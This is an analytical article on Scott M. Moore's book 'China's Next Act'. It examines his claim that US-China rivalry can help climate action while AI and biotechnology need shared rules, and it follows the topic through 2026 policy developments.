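# Scott M. Moore's "China's Next Act" (2022): sustainability, technology and China's rise

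## The book, its author and its central claim

*China's Next Act* is a book on China's place in the world by the American political scientist Scott M. Moore. Oxford University Press published it in the summer of 2022, when Moore ran the University of Pennsylvania's China programs. He is now a managing director of Penn Global, the university's international office, and a practice professor of political science, according to his Penn Global staff page.

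Moore thinks two groups of problems, sustainability and emerging technologies, will do more to decide where China goes than trade, military power and the contest with the United States, the usual focus of discussion about its rise. He uses "sustainability" to cover pandemics as well as climate change. Emerging technologies are fast-moving fields, such as artificial intelligence (AI) and gene editing, whose uses and rules remain unsettled. That much is not very controversial, but his view of rivalry is unusual. He thinks it can speed the spread of clean energy, while AI and biotechnology need much more joint work than they get. In a late 2022 interview, ChinaFile's *China's Next Act*, he said Americans have this "approximately backwards", since they tend to assume that climate change calls for cooperation with China and that technology is where the two countries compete.

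### From the China desk to the book

Soon after graduate school, Moore spent a year (2015–16) on the US State Department's China desk, where he covered environment, science, technology and health (ESTH). He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2022) that giving all of that to one person fresh from a narrow doctorate sounded "somewhere between laughable and downright dangerous". He also tells the story in the book's preface.

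The portfolio was relatively minor when he arrived. Over that year, climate became one of the most important subjects between the two governments, perhaps the most important, as he recalled in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast interview *China Plays Competitor, and Collaborator, in the Energy Transition*. The Obama administration needed China for the Paris Agreement, the 2015 accord under which each country sets its own climate targets. Officials called climate the "bright spot" of a relationship that was already strained in other areas. The two countries were also working together against an Ebola outbreak. Some in the administration thought such joint work might also draw China into the international system and give the whole relationship a firmer base.

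By 2022 Moore had concluded that the hope had failed on both counts, "at least for now", and he wanted to understand why. In a university interview, *Can China stop climate change?* (Baker, 2022), he said the book also grew out of two of his classes at Penn, because he could find few academic books that covered these subjects in depth in relation to China.

He attributes the failure partly to quarrels over Taiwan and human rights that spilled into climate talks. But he told the Kleinman Center that its root lies in values, and the interviewer read out a passage from the book about "deep normative differences" over what protecting the planet means and why anyone should do it. Beijing and Western capitals both hope that clean technology will bring new industries and jobs, but their other motives differ. Moore puts most weight on the Communist Party's fear that pollution will set off protests.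 By his recollection, environmental protests made up roughly 40 to 50 percent of all protests in the run-up to the end of Taiwan's military government in the late 1980s, a precedent that worries China's leaders. So the state runs environmental policy itself and tightly restricts independent groups.

Values can't be the whole explanation, since the same differences existed in 2015, when the two governments helped secure the Paris Agreement. Moore partly answers this by saying that even when relations were good, cooperation did much less to cut emissions than people had hoped, so there was less success to explain than the diplomacy suggested.

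### What Moore means by his main terms

Committee of 100's *Scott Moore*, a later profile, summarizes the book as a study of China's part in providing global public goods at a time of rivalry. Asian Review of Books' *China's Next Act*, a review of the book, describes a global public good as something that benefits everyone and that no single country can provide. A stable climate is the standard example. Because each country enjoys such goods whether or not it contributes, each is tempted to rely on others to provide them. The review's example is China's release of the full COVID-19 genome in January 2020, which made people everywhere safer. This fits the definition only loosely, because China provided the genome alone. It is a better example of a contribution to a larger good, early warning of pandemics, which needs many countries.

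Moore complained to the National Committee that people talk endlessly about cooperation and competition with China without saying what either word means, and he tries to define both early in the book. He uses cooperation to mean dealings that both sides consider worthwhile apart from any material gain, and from which both expect to benefit about equally. The joint effort against Ebola is a fair example. Competition means that the two sides still talk and trade, but each aims to come out ahead. This can happen inside a shared institution, as it did with the standards for 5G mobile networks. Every country wanted a common standard, but each had reason to want one that suited its own firms. According to Asian Review of Books, the International Telecommunication Union, then under Chinese leadership, chose standards in 2018 that benefited the Chinese company Huawei.

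These definitions depend on motives and on how the sides expect to divide the gains, so talks or a signed agreement between two governments don't settle which word applies. This makes the claim that competition can help the climate less surprising, because "competition" in this sense leaves room for negotiation and even for treaties. Moore does not dispute that climate change needs collective action, and he thinks the world will at some point need a binding agreement with penalties for countries that break it. The definitions also make the claim harder to test, since two governments could sign the same agreement with cooperative or competitive motives, and an outsider might not be able to tell which.

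### The argument, and the reversal

According to the library catalogue's summary, *China's Next Act* (Moore, 2022) argues that nobody can deal with climate change, pandemics or dangerous technologies without China, and that these problems are also changing China's economy and foreign policy. On climate, the need to include China follows almost directly from its emissions, which Moore told the Kleinman Center make up about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide emitted this century. In foreign policy, for example, Moore thinks Beijing has been most successful at presenting itself as the equal of the United States and the European Union in climate diplomacy.

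Problems this important also give rivals new things to fight over, economically, geopolitically and ideologically. In a later paper, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Climate Action in the Age of Great Power Rivalry*, Moore argued that climate cooperation between the two largest emitters can't be a purely environmental matter, because they also have the two largest economies and the two most capable militaries. According to the publisher's description of Moore (2023), *China's Next Act*, Beijing has grasped this and other governments need to do the same. The danger is that China and the West settle on different rules and standards for problems that need common ones. Moore therefore writes, in a line quoted by ChinaFile's interviewer, that "all countries need China to succeed, and vice versa". He explained that success would mean a China that beats its own targets for cutting carbon,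 moves to less polluting growth, and helps to write the rules for AI and biotechnology.

In Moore's argument, whether rivalry helps or hurts depends on what each problem requires. He told ChinaFile that solving climate change is "really about deploying clean technologies at a much greater scale". Rivals can do that separately, and every solar panel helps, whatever the motive for building it. The risks of AI or gene editing call for restraint, and one country's restraint achieves little if the other carries on. According to the publisher's description, competition in clean technology can be good for the planet, but in other areas it could be catastrophic.

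Pandemics fit this scheme badly. Moore files them under sustainability, the half of his subject where he thinks people overrate cooperation, yet preventing them depends on countries sharing data with each other. His examples of helpful rivalry in the ChinaFile interview all concern climate, specifically cutting emissions and raising the investment needed to adapt to a warmer world. The reversal is more accurately read as a contrast between climate and emerging technologies, with public health closer to the technologies.

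The usual view was only partly the opposite of Moore's. A good example is Blinken (2022), *The Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China*, a speech given on May 26, 2022, a few weeks before the book appeared. In it the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, set out the Biden administration's China policy, promising to compete with confidence, cooperate wherever possible and contest where necessary. His list of areas for cooperation began with climate and went on to COVID-19, arms control, narcotics, food and the world economy. He discussed AI and biotechnology under investment at home, as fields that Beijing was determined to lead and where the competition was America's to lose. Moore thinks this division between cooperation and competition is backwards. But Blinken also said that competing on clean energy and climate policy "can produce results that benefit everyone", so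 Moore's case for competing on climate was already official policy, if only in a sentence. His case for cooperating on technology had no counterpart in Blinken's list, and it is the bolder claim.

Moore's strongest wording comes from an interview, and other accounts of the book are milder. An earlier author note on ChinaFile gave the working title as *Rethinking China's Rise*, with a subtitle about new ways both to compete and to cooperate, favouring neither. Perry World House's *Book Talk* (2022), for Penn's own event, presents the book as arguing that Americans should balance competition with cooperation. Moore also hedges, saying that climate does need cooperation "to a degree" and qualifying "backwards" with "approximately", so his argument is about where the emphasis should fall.

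### From Clinton's speech to the need for norms

According to Asian Review of Books, the book opens with President Bill Clinton's speech to students in Beijing on June 29, 1998. The official text, Clinton (1998), *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Students at Beijing University*, shows why the speech suits Moore's purpose. Clinton told the students that problems such as environmental damage and the spread of weapons cross borders and that "no nation can solve them alone". He warned that China would soon overtake the United States as the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and spoke of bringing American clean energy technology to China. He also said he had felt "a steady breeze of freedom" on his visit, and argued that a freer flow of information and more respect for dissent would make China stronger and more stable.

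The environmental forecast came true within about a decade, but the political hope did not. Clean technology flowed largely from China rather than to it, because China became the biggest manufacturer of wind and solar equipment. As the reviewer reads him, Moore still wants liberal values to win but thinks the evidence now calls for a much less ambitious Western policy.

His first chapter, "The End of Growth and the Return of Ideology", deals with the China that emerged instead. "End" is an overstatement, because the economy was still growing, though more slowly. Asian Review of Books highlights his points that services now make up more than half of output, that exports have shrunk sharply as a share of it, and that the party has strengthened protection for patents and other intellectual property because growth now depends more on invention at home. In the interview with Baker, Moore said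 the leadership sees AI, robotics and biotechnology as a promising way to keep incomes rising as population growth slows, and to skip some of the stages that richer countries went through. Meanwhile, droughts, floods and epidemics hold back the same economy. Sustainability therefore affects growth mostly as a threat, and technology mostly as an opportunity.

Ideology matters because of what the party has at stake. The Kleinman Center's interviewer suggested that the party takes a top-down approach to environmental problems and innovation because its handling of them is critical to its legitimacy. Moore agreed, and added that heavy state direction itself causes friction with other countries. Clinton had expected economic change to loosen political control. In Moore's account, the party has kept control of both the economy and the environmental movement, and its differences with the West over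 values now hinder work on shared problems.

The rest of the book runs as follows, with titles from the catalogue.

- Chapter 2, "Doctor's Orders: China and the Politics of Public Health Cooperation", is about pandemics and China's part in preventing them.
- Chapter 3, "The Unlikely Environmentalist: China and the Race to Save the Planet", covers climate and the environment, where Moore borrows from other scholars the term "authoritarian environmentalism" for China's state-led approach.
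- In chapter 4, "The Global Talent Show: Knowledge Production, Human Capital, and Mobility Amid China's Rise", he argues that researchers do more and better work when they write with colleagues abroad and collaborate with industry.
- Chapter 5, "The Fight for the Future: Technological Development, Deployment, and Competition", rests on a distinction he also drew for the Kleinman Center, between deploying mature technology, where China's factories give it the edge, and developing the next generation, where he expects state direction to waste money.
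- Chapter 6, "Data Dilemmas: Information Security, Privacy, and Networks", concerns who controls information, at a time when China has passed privacy laws much like Western ones and some of Europe's largest ports run on LOGINK, a program from its transport ministry.
- Chapter 7, "The Need for Norms", makes the case for writing shared rules on emerging technologies together with China, with gene editing and synthetic biology getting closer attention than AI.
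- The conclusion, "How China's Next Act Shapes the Future", offers lessons on how to work with China all the same, among them letting companies, universities and cities take the lead.

Moore said on the Kleinman Center's energy podcast that the book's basic message was mainly about sustainability. But the contents page lists four chapters on knowledge, technology, data and rules, and only two on health and the environment.

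Moore told ChinaFile that his main audience was "not inside the beltway", meaning outside political Washington. He wrote above all for business, then for universities and other non-governmental bodies, because he thinks people on both sides can still change something there. He told Baker that he pictured a reader who knows a little about China, perhaps through a supply chain or some study of the language, but isn't a specialist. The notes to a podcast interview, Metacast's *Scott Moore, "China's Next Act"* (2022), include advice for firms to spread suppliers across more countries and prepare for "data de-globalization", in which moving data across borders gets steadily harder.

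The book came out about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. When Moore wrote that AI needed cooperation with China, few people outside the field had used a capable chatbot. On AI, his reviewer was struck by China's huge output of research papers and its reliance on programming tools from Google and Facebook.

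## Climate and clean energy: where Moore thinks rivalry can help

Moore uses "virtuous competition" to mean rivalry whose side effects help everyone. He also hopes for a "green geopolitics", in which the contest between the United States and China pushes other countries and firms to invest in clean technology. He argues that cutting emissions depends on building far more clean energy equipment and inventing better versions of it, and that governments that fear falling behind a rival will pay for both. In his view, the benefits then reach countries that paid nothing, because cheap solar panels can be shipped anywhere and a ton of carbon dioxide avoided in one country helps all the others.

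### From rivalry to lower emissions

Moore has given two versions of the first step. In the ChinaFile interview he stressed deploying more of the technology that already works. A few months later he told the Kleinman Center that competition helps most with next-generation technology, such as better storage, hydrogen and electric aircraft. He also said on MCJ's climate podcast, in *China's Role in the Global Energy Transition* (2023), that today's clean technology won't get the world to net zero. The second version is easier to defend, because two countries that duplicate each other's research may find different answers, even if they waste some money. Duplicating factories mostly makes panels more expensive.

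Moore had already argued that rivalry makes governments spend before the book, in his 2020 article for The Diplomat, *The New Geopolitics of Climate Change*. His two main examples came after he had written the book, and he raised them in interviews. One is the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which subsidized clean energy and favoured American factories. President Biden justified it partly as a way to compete with China, and the European Union responded with its own industrial plan.

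The other is COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt in November 2022, where developing countries pressed China for money to help them adapt to a warmer world. The United States and its allies encouraged them in order to isolate Beijing. Moore told the Kleinman Center that China "eventually conceded" to a separate fund for the most vulnerable countries. In his 2024 paper for the center, however, the surprise is that the United States and the EU agreed to support the fund, partly to isolate China and press it to contribute. Both accounts give rivalry some credit, but agreeing to a fund doesn't guarantee that countries will pay into it, and Moore said it was too early to know whether the money would help.

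The same paper's stronger example is Europe's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU set a target of 42.5 percent renewable energy by 2030 and put 210 billion euros toward the change. Its solar capacity grew by nearly half between 2021 and 2022. But Europe's motive was to replace gas it could no longer count on, rather than to beat a competitor. Germany also burned more coal for a while.

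China has built the most clean energy, so its motives matter most. Moore gave MCJ four, in rough order of importance: future industries, public demand for cleaner air and water, exposure to climate risk, and energy security. Only energy security has much to do with military rivalry, since the United States could cut off fuel shipments through the Strait of Malacca in a war. The pursuit of future industries is economic competition, but some of the most useful competition seems to have started with something close to cooperation. According to the 2024 paper, foreign contacts and non-governmental organizations helped persuade Beijing that clean technology would pay.

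The third step has better support. On the Hoover Institution podcast *China Green Power Gray Reality* (2025), Elizabeth Economy interviewed Moore and Joanna Lewis, who has studied China's clean energy industry for more than 20 years. Lewis cited a calculation that one year of China's clean energy exports had cut global emissions by 1 percent. Moore explained that China has so much to export because subsidies produced more factories than the home market could absorb, price wars cut profits to almost nothing, and firms now have to sell abroad to grow.

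Benefits can also spread to the rival. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Battling for Batteries* reports that in 2013 the Chinese company Wanxiang bought A123 Systems, an American battery maker with federal backing, out of bankruptcy. By then, Washington had put $2.4 billion into battery grants. The climate benefit of a battery factory is the same whoever owns it, but the taxpayers who helped pay for it may care about ownership, and the second step of the argument needs their support.

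### Why Moore expects little from climate diplomacy

Moore had doubts about climate diplomacy between the United States and China even when it produced agreements. When the two governments issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate talks in November 2021, he called it "primarily symbolic" in *China's Energy and Climate Balancing Act*, published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. The main exception he saw was a promise to stop illegal timber imports.

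Moore traces the weakness to "authoritarian environmentalism". Gilman, in *China's Environmental Authoritarianism*, explains the term as a model in which central, technocratic elites make and enforce environmental policy with little public participation. Moore also points to the party's fear of environmental protests. He cites Taiwan, where a wave of such protests preceded the end of military rule, and milder cases in South Korea and in Central and Eastern Europe. He says Beijing has tried for some 30 years to prevent these protests and to absorb any popular environmental movement into the state.

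Central control is looser in practice than the label implies. Moore told MCJ that Beijing sets targets for almost everything but lets local governments decide how to meet them, which he calls a "free agent system". Each official gets a kind of report card that affects promotion. It used to be based on growth, social order and the one-child policy, and since about 2015 it has included more environmental targets. These incentives can backfire. In the 2021 interview, Moore mentioned evidence that some local officials were raising emissions before the national peak, due by 2030, to make later cuts easier. Xiang and Lo (2024), in *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0*, also find that recent practice differs subtly from the older accounts.

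All this explains why foreign environmental groups struggle in China. It explains less well why governments fail to agree on emissions, since a ruling party that fears protests over dirty air has a reason to burn less coal. Moore's 2024 paper relies more on the temptation to leave the burden of cutting emissions to other countries, which democracies face too.

### Foreign designs, Chinese factories

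In several interviews, Moore has said that someone planning the energy transition from scratch, without political constraints, would take mostly foreign designs, make the equipment in Chinese factories, and export it to everyone. When he proposed this in 2022 and 2023, he thought foreign firms held most of the advanced intellectual property, while China had economies of scale that nobody could match and a strong position at every stage from mining to finished product. He told MCJ that on a visit to the United Arab Emirates he found that plans for renewables and hydrogen depended entirely on Chinese equipment.

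The cheapest manufacturing may not be the cleanest. In the same interview, Moore said that China emits about twice as much carbon per unit of output as the European average, so the same factories might have emitted less in another country. He offered this as a thought exercise, and it does not account for how much slower and more expensive the build-out might have been elsewhere.

He thinks the plan is politically impossible in any case. Western firms complain that Chinese competitors took their technology, sometimes through forced transfers, and then undercut them with state support. China introduced a guaranteed price for solar power in the early 2010s, and cheap loans from state banks have since replaced much of the direct aid. Another problem is forced labour in Xinjiang, a western region that produces about 25 percent of the world's polysilicon for solar panels, according to an article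 on abuses in the industry (CRI, 2025). Buyers can't easily treat this as one more trade dispute, because part of the low price may come from the abuse.

So governments build parallel supply chains, which Moore concedes will cost more and need more public money. He hopes that countries with their own industries to protect will also invest more in future technology. But the thought experiment counts against the version of his argument he gave ChinaFile. If the aim is to deploy existing technology as fast as possible, the best plan is a division of labour between countries, and rivalry is the main obstacle to that.

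### Tariffs, and what is left of the American effort

In a 2025 Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview, *U.S.–China Competition in the Age of Trump's Energy Law*, Moore said the Biden administration's tariffs on panels that Chinese firms made in Southeast Asia had sharply raised American solar prices. He called this very counterproductive for the climate. His 2024 paper had already urged governments to avoid protectionist policies on clean technology, while admitting that such policies may help win support for the spending. Protectionism is a serious problem for virtuous competition, because a politician who promotes clean energy as a way to beat China will find it hard to explain why the panels should come from China.

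In 2025 China used its own leverage by restricting exports of critical minerals, which go into wind turbines and batteries. In October it announced much wider controls on rare earths. Moore told the Hoover Institution that the October rules looked like "a bit of an own goal", because they pushed other countries to look for new suppliers.

The American subsidies lasted about three years in their original form. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 removed the tax credits for wind and solar but, as Lewis noted on the podcast, kept them for batteries and some other technologies. Moore added that hydrogen, geothermal and nuclear power also kept support, and in some cases gained it. According to China Focus' *Reputation, Strategy, and Green Development w/ Alex Wang* (2026), the United States left the UN climate convention in January 2026, and in February its environment agency finished repealing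 the finding that federal limits on greenhouse gases were based on.

No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, though Moore and Lewis have both described it as bipartisan. So the appeal to rivalry with China had not won over the party that later took power. Moore wonders whether the law would have built more support without high inflation, and says nobody will ever know.

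Moore told the Kleinman Center that a race to the top seemed possible when he wrote the book, but that under the second Trump administration "it's not really a priority to compete with China in clean energy". As he reads it, the US strategy is to defend the country's share of fossil fuel sales while demand lasts, because it is better placed in fossil fuels than in clean manufacturing. This is still competition in Moore's sense, but it pushes emissions up. The biggest weakness in his argument is that a country falling behind in clean energy can compete in another industry instead of spending more to catch up.

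### Who makes the advances

In 2023 Moore expected the biggest advances in clean technology to come from outside China, and told MCJ that Chinese firms were mostly "not in the lead" on the next generation. His reasons were that officials are bad at picking winners, that local governments like to build impressive innovation parks regardless of what happens inside them, and that a crackdown on technology entrepreneurs had discouraged people from becoming too successful. He still expected some innovation from China, but of "higher volume, lower quality".

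This has held up poorly for batteries. Lewis said on the Hoover podcast that China had already overtaken the West in lithium-ion technology, leaving its firms little to import. *A New Phase for the U.S. Battery Industry*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts China's share of the world's capacity to make battery cells at 75 to 85 percent, against about 5 percent each for the United States and the EU. Market share alone doesn't prove inventiveness, but Shih (2025), in *Will Tariffs Drive Domestic Innovation*, argues that the Chinese battery makers CATL and BYD used their huge home market to learn how to make batteries more cheaply, and are now almost impossible to challenge. If firms learn to improve products by making them at scale, developing technology and deploying it are less separate than Moore assumed. CATL now licenses Chinese battery technology to Ford for electric cars built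 in the United States, the reverse of Moore's thought experiment.

Moore is gloomy about American manufacturing in his later work on batteries. In *We barely recycle any EV batteries*, an article for The Hill, Moore and Craig-Scheckman (2025) found that Chinese firms control nearly every stage of the supply chain. They saw an opening only in recycling. Americans recycle about 5 percent of their lithium-ion batteries, compared with 99 percent of lead-acid car batteries, and they proposed tax credits, federal purchasing rules and faster permits to raise the lithium-ion rate. They acknowledged that recycling could reduce imports but never end them. Six months later, Lewis said China was becoming very advanced in battery recycling.

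The outcome in solar is less settled. China makes more than 90 percent of the world's modules, and both Moore and Lewis doubt that American firms can ever compete on the standard silicon kind. Moore bet on a successor, with perovskites, a different class of light-absorbing material, as a leading contender. China's dominance in silicon doesn't show who will bring that successor to market. Moore has since pointed to enhanced geothermal energy, which uses drilling methods from fracking, as a better field for the United States, and his one piece of advice to President Trump on the podcast was "make fusion work". China also aims to lead in fusion, as well as hydrogen, under the Five-Year Plan it approved in March 2026, according to Hart, Hill and Iverson in *China is planning decades ahead on clean energy*.

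### China's emissions and targets

China has promised that its emissions will peak before 2030 and reach net zero by 2060. These targets do little to specify how fast emissions must fall between those dates. In 2025 China added a pledge to cut emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 percent by 2035. Moore told the Hoover Institution that this was the country's first specific target for reducing emissions, but that it still falls short of what global climate goals require.

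Coal matters most, and its share of China's electricity fell from 60 to 55 percent in about 18 months. Moore called this probably the best climate news in a long time. Lewis said renewables were now covering all the growth in electricity demand. Moore still expects China to burn fossil fuels well into the future, partly because storage lags behind the new wind and solar capacity. A 2026 news item carried by The Daily Climate's *How China raced ahead on clean energy while America clung to oil* reported China's steepest quarterly fall in carbon dioxide emissions since the pandemic. It attributed the fall to energy shocks from the war in Iran, so the episode looks more like what happened in Europe after the invasion of Ukraine than like a race with the United States.

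## Pandemics, biotechnology and AI: where Moore thinks cooperation is needed

Public health is Moore's simplest case for working with China. No government gains from an epidemic, and a virus that one country fails to catch can soon reach the others. In the book he calls China a "pandemic hotspot", referring mostly to its geography and farming. He and his Penn colleague Zeke Emanuel had earlier explained the idea in Good Authority's *Economics, not politics, helps explain why coronavirus and other diseases started*. New viruses tend to appear where many people live close to many kinds of animals, especially where farms and roads are spreading into wild land. Several regions fit that description, but southern China has better plane and train links to the rest of the world than most of them. In 2003, SARS reached Toronto within days of arriving in Hong Kong.

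Moore blames the slow response on China's health system rather than its geography. The system is decentralized and badly funded, and news of an outbreak is slow to reach officials with the authority to act. Those officials often lack the means to respond, which gives them a reason to hide the problem. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Huang found a pattern of cover-up and inaction similar to that of SARS, even though China had improved its disease surveillance in between.

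The release of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 is the best example of what China can contribute. It let laboratories abroad begin designing tests and vaccines before they had a sample of the virus. But scientists deserve more of the credit than the state. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published the sequence through a colleague in Sydney on January 11, before the government shared its own, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

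Moore doesn't expect China's political system to become more open about disease, but he thinks the United States, China and other governments could still support scientific networks and build up disease surveillance and vaccination across borders. This modest programme wouldn't require anyone to change their values, but someone would have to report what the surveillance finds, and Huang thinks China's system has twice failed to do that.

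### The case for shared rules on technology

Moore argues that some new technologies could do catastrophic harm and are easy to obtain. His main example is gene editing, especially CRISPR, a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen point. In a 2022 article for ChinaFile, Moore and Abigail Coplin contrasted biotechnology with computer chips, which require expensive equipment and hard-to-acquire manufacturing skills. Some biotechnology has indeed become cheap. According to a US commission's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*, sequencing a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000, while a machine that prints DNA costs tens of thousands. However, cheap equipment doesn't make a dangerous virus easy to design. Moore and Coplin also dismiss fears of Chinese genetic enhancement for military use as "wildly exaggerated".

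The United States and China lead in these fields, so rules that both adopted would cover much of the most advanced research. Neither country can protect itself with its own laws alone, because researchers can do dangerous work "virtually anywhere" and a new virus would not stay in one country. But if the work can happen anywhere, an agreement between the two would leave much of it uncovered unless other countries adopted the same rules.

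Moore thinks rivalry makes matters worse because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to relax its rules. His own advice is a mild example. In *China's role in the global biotechnology sector and implications for U.S. policy*, a brief for the Brookings Institution, Moore (2020) observed that favourable regulation had helped China catch up in CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that modifies immune cells. He suggested that the United States consider making its own rules more flexible. That may well be good for patients, but the same reasoning could leave both countries with weaker rules than either wanted if it were applied to riskier research.

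Moore concludes that the two countries need common norms. According to the publisher's description, reprinted by Capital Spectator (2022), "only cooperation" can lower the risks of AI and other such technologies. "Only" goes too far, since a country that secures its own laboratories also lowers the risk. The argument would be more defensible as the claim that national rules leave a serious gap.

Moore already held most of this view in 2020. He proposed an official dialogue on biosafety and biosecurity, building on unofficial talks between experts, and compared it to past cooperation on nuclear security. He argued that terrorists with gene-editing tools threatened both countries. But he was more suspicious of Chinese firms then than in 2022. In the brief he treated the theft and misuse of biomedical data as a more immediate worry than new weapons, and noted that Chinese actors seemed to have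 collected foreigners' data covertly. By 2022 he and Coplin called Chinese firms' collection of such data abroad a "dubious concern". They argued that the Chinese company BGI, which gathered data from millions of prenatal tests, was doing roughly what its foreign competitors did.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Moore's main cautionary tale is about the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. He wanted to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried, by disabling a gene called CCR5. Doctors already had safer ways to keep the virus from the children, and any change to an embryo's DNA can pass to later generations.

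Several safeguards failed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting embryos used in research, but carried no serious penalty. A court later found that He Jiankui's team had forged its ethics approval, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, since China had no criminal law on gene editing itself. There was also an international norm against creating gene-edited babies. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit with the American and British academies. The summit's organizers called such births irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad social agreement.

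China then tightened its laws. An amendment that took effect in 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. The Biosecurity Law, also translated as the Biosafety Law, took effect the same year. According to Pandora Report's *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law* (2021), it covers ethics as well as biodefence and public health, and lets the State Council, China's cabinet, lead investigations. Moore and Coplin rank China's legislation among the strictest in the world, "on paper at least".

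The case supports Moore's claim that a small team with ordinary tools can break a limit that most scientists accept. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because He Jiankui was working against his own government's guidelines and there is little sign that competition with the United States caused the failure. It also complicates the argument for international norms, because American and Chinese academies had agreed on one three years earlier and it didn't stop him. The main remedy afterwards was a national law that carried a prison sentence. The norm may still have helped by making it easy for almost everyone, including Beijing, to condemn what he had done. Without similar laws elsewhere, another scientist could avoid the law by moving to a different country.

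### What Moore says about AI and data

Moore gives biotechnology more attention than AI. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that he focused "most intently" in the book on gene editing and synthetic biology. His points about AI are broader. He says the United States and China need "rules of the road", and that national governments can't keep up with change, so much of the work falls to companies, universities and laboratories. He also told ChinaFile that Chinese technology firms often have very different interests from the party's. He didn't say in either interview what the rules should forbid.

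The claim about easy access fits AI less well than biotechnology. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, so only a few companies can do it. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, others can run and alter it, so misusing a model is much easier than training one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with the full weights to follow later that month. According to *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), an episode of the China podcast Sinica, K3 comes close to the best American models on a number of coding tasks.

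Disease surveillance and biotechnology both depend on data, and Moore's chapter on data explains why sharing it has become harder. In Oxford University Press' *What's next for China?* (2022), he blamed increasingly fragmented rules. In medicine, for example, China declared biomedical data a "national strategic resource" in 2016 and two years later used its rules to shut down several research projects, including one between Peking University and Oxford. Under the Biosecurity Law, which Moore and Coplin consider very strict, China also claims sovereignty over its genetic resources. The law may therefore make laboratories safer but also hinder joint research.

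Moore accepts limits on exchange. Chinese authorities collected genetic data from Uyghurs and large numbers of Han men without informed consent, sometimes with help from American researchers and equipment. He and Coplin wanted to ban exports of such equipment to the organizations involved.

### Could the two countries agree on rules and keep them?

ChinaFile's interviewer asked Moore roughly why cooperation on AI should be easier if differing values had helped to defeat cooperation on climate. He replied that governments aren't the only ones involved, and that firms and universities have interests of their own. When she pressed him, he conceded that this was "a second-best option" and that governments would have to reach an arrangement in the end, so his answer only postpones the problem.

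A better defence of Moore is that the two sides can fear the same thing even if their values differ. Cutting emissions costs a country money now, and most of the benefit goes to other people, but a government that keeps dangerous viruses away from terrorists protects its own citizens first. Asian Review of Books compares this to the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on polio vaccine trials although their values were at least as far apart.

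Critics reply that Beijing misuses biotechnology. According to *The Biotech Battlefield*, China is already using the life sciences for surveillance and population control. Araz, in *China Adopts Biotechnology Regulation, Amid Authoritarianism Concerns*, doubts that China's new biotechnology rules are sincere, expects it to seek standards that suit its own interests, and wants other countries to curtail its influence. This is a strong objection to writing rules on genetic privacy with China, but a much weaker one to rules on handling dangerous viruses, because Beijing has no obvious reason to want an accident.

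AI falls somewhere in between, partly because the Chinese *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", as Sinica's guests discussed. The 2020 law has two English names for the same reason. An official who wants "safe" AI might mean a model that won't help to build a weapon, or one that won't embarrass the party. Still, Chinese and American concerns overlap more than they used to. China's AI safety researchers used to concentrate on bias and deepfakes, and now also study weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, similar to those that worry American laboratories.

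Checking compliance may be the harder problem, and Moore's comparison with nuclear security does little to help his case. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium because it is scarce and difficult to make. Dangerous biological work needs little space and uses the same equipment as ordinary medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. As this work becomes easier to do anywhere, the world needs rules more, but compliance becomes harder to verify. AI training is easier to spot because it takes large data centres, but an outsider can't tell from the building what a company is training.

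Verification matters less when the danger comes from people whom both governments want to stop. China, for example, had its own reasons to punish He Jiankui. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019, American and Chinese experts explore whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by such people. In *How the US and China can step back from the battle for AI supremacy*, MacCarthy suggests an easier first step, which is to exchange information about risks and how to assess them without expecting an agreement yet.

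Cooperation won't work if each side thinks that rules will make it lose its lead. The US commission that reported the falling price of gene sequencing drew the opposite conclusion from Moore's, that America would be stronger if it won the biotechnology race. Military planners are also interested in biotechnology. According to a Wilson Center report, US intelligence listed gene editing in 2016 as a possible source of new weapons of mass destruction, and a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University discusses the military uses of biotechnology.

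The AI race may be less rigid than it sounds. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes two different strategies, with America ahead in advanced models and software and China ahead in robots and other physical uses of AI. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that American AI companies cite China as the reason they can't slow down, though the strongest pressure on them comes from one another. If she is right, a deal with Beijing would do more to remove their excuse than to reduce that pressure. Rules probably have the best chance where breaking them brings little advantage, as with gene-edited babies, and the worst chance at the front of AI development, where a company or country that paused could lose its lead.

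### Where dealings stand in late 2026

In early 2026 there was little official cooperation on AI between the United States and China. Researchers kept meeting, for instance at Fudan University in March, but cooperation on policy had not survived, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Trump and Xi then agreed at their Beijing summit in May to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In July, Xi gave his longest public statement on AI at a conference in Shanghai. He called for constant work "to forestall loss of control" and announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members.

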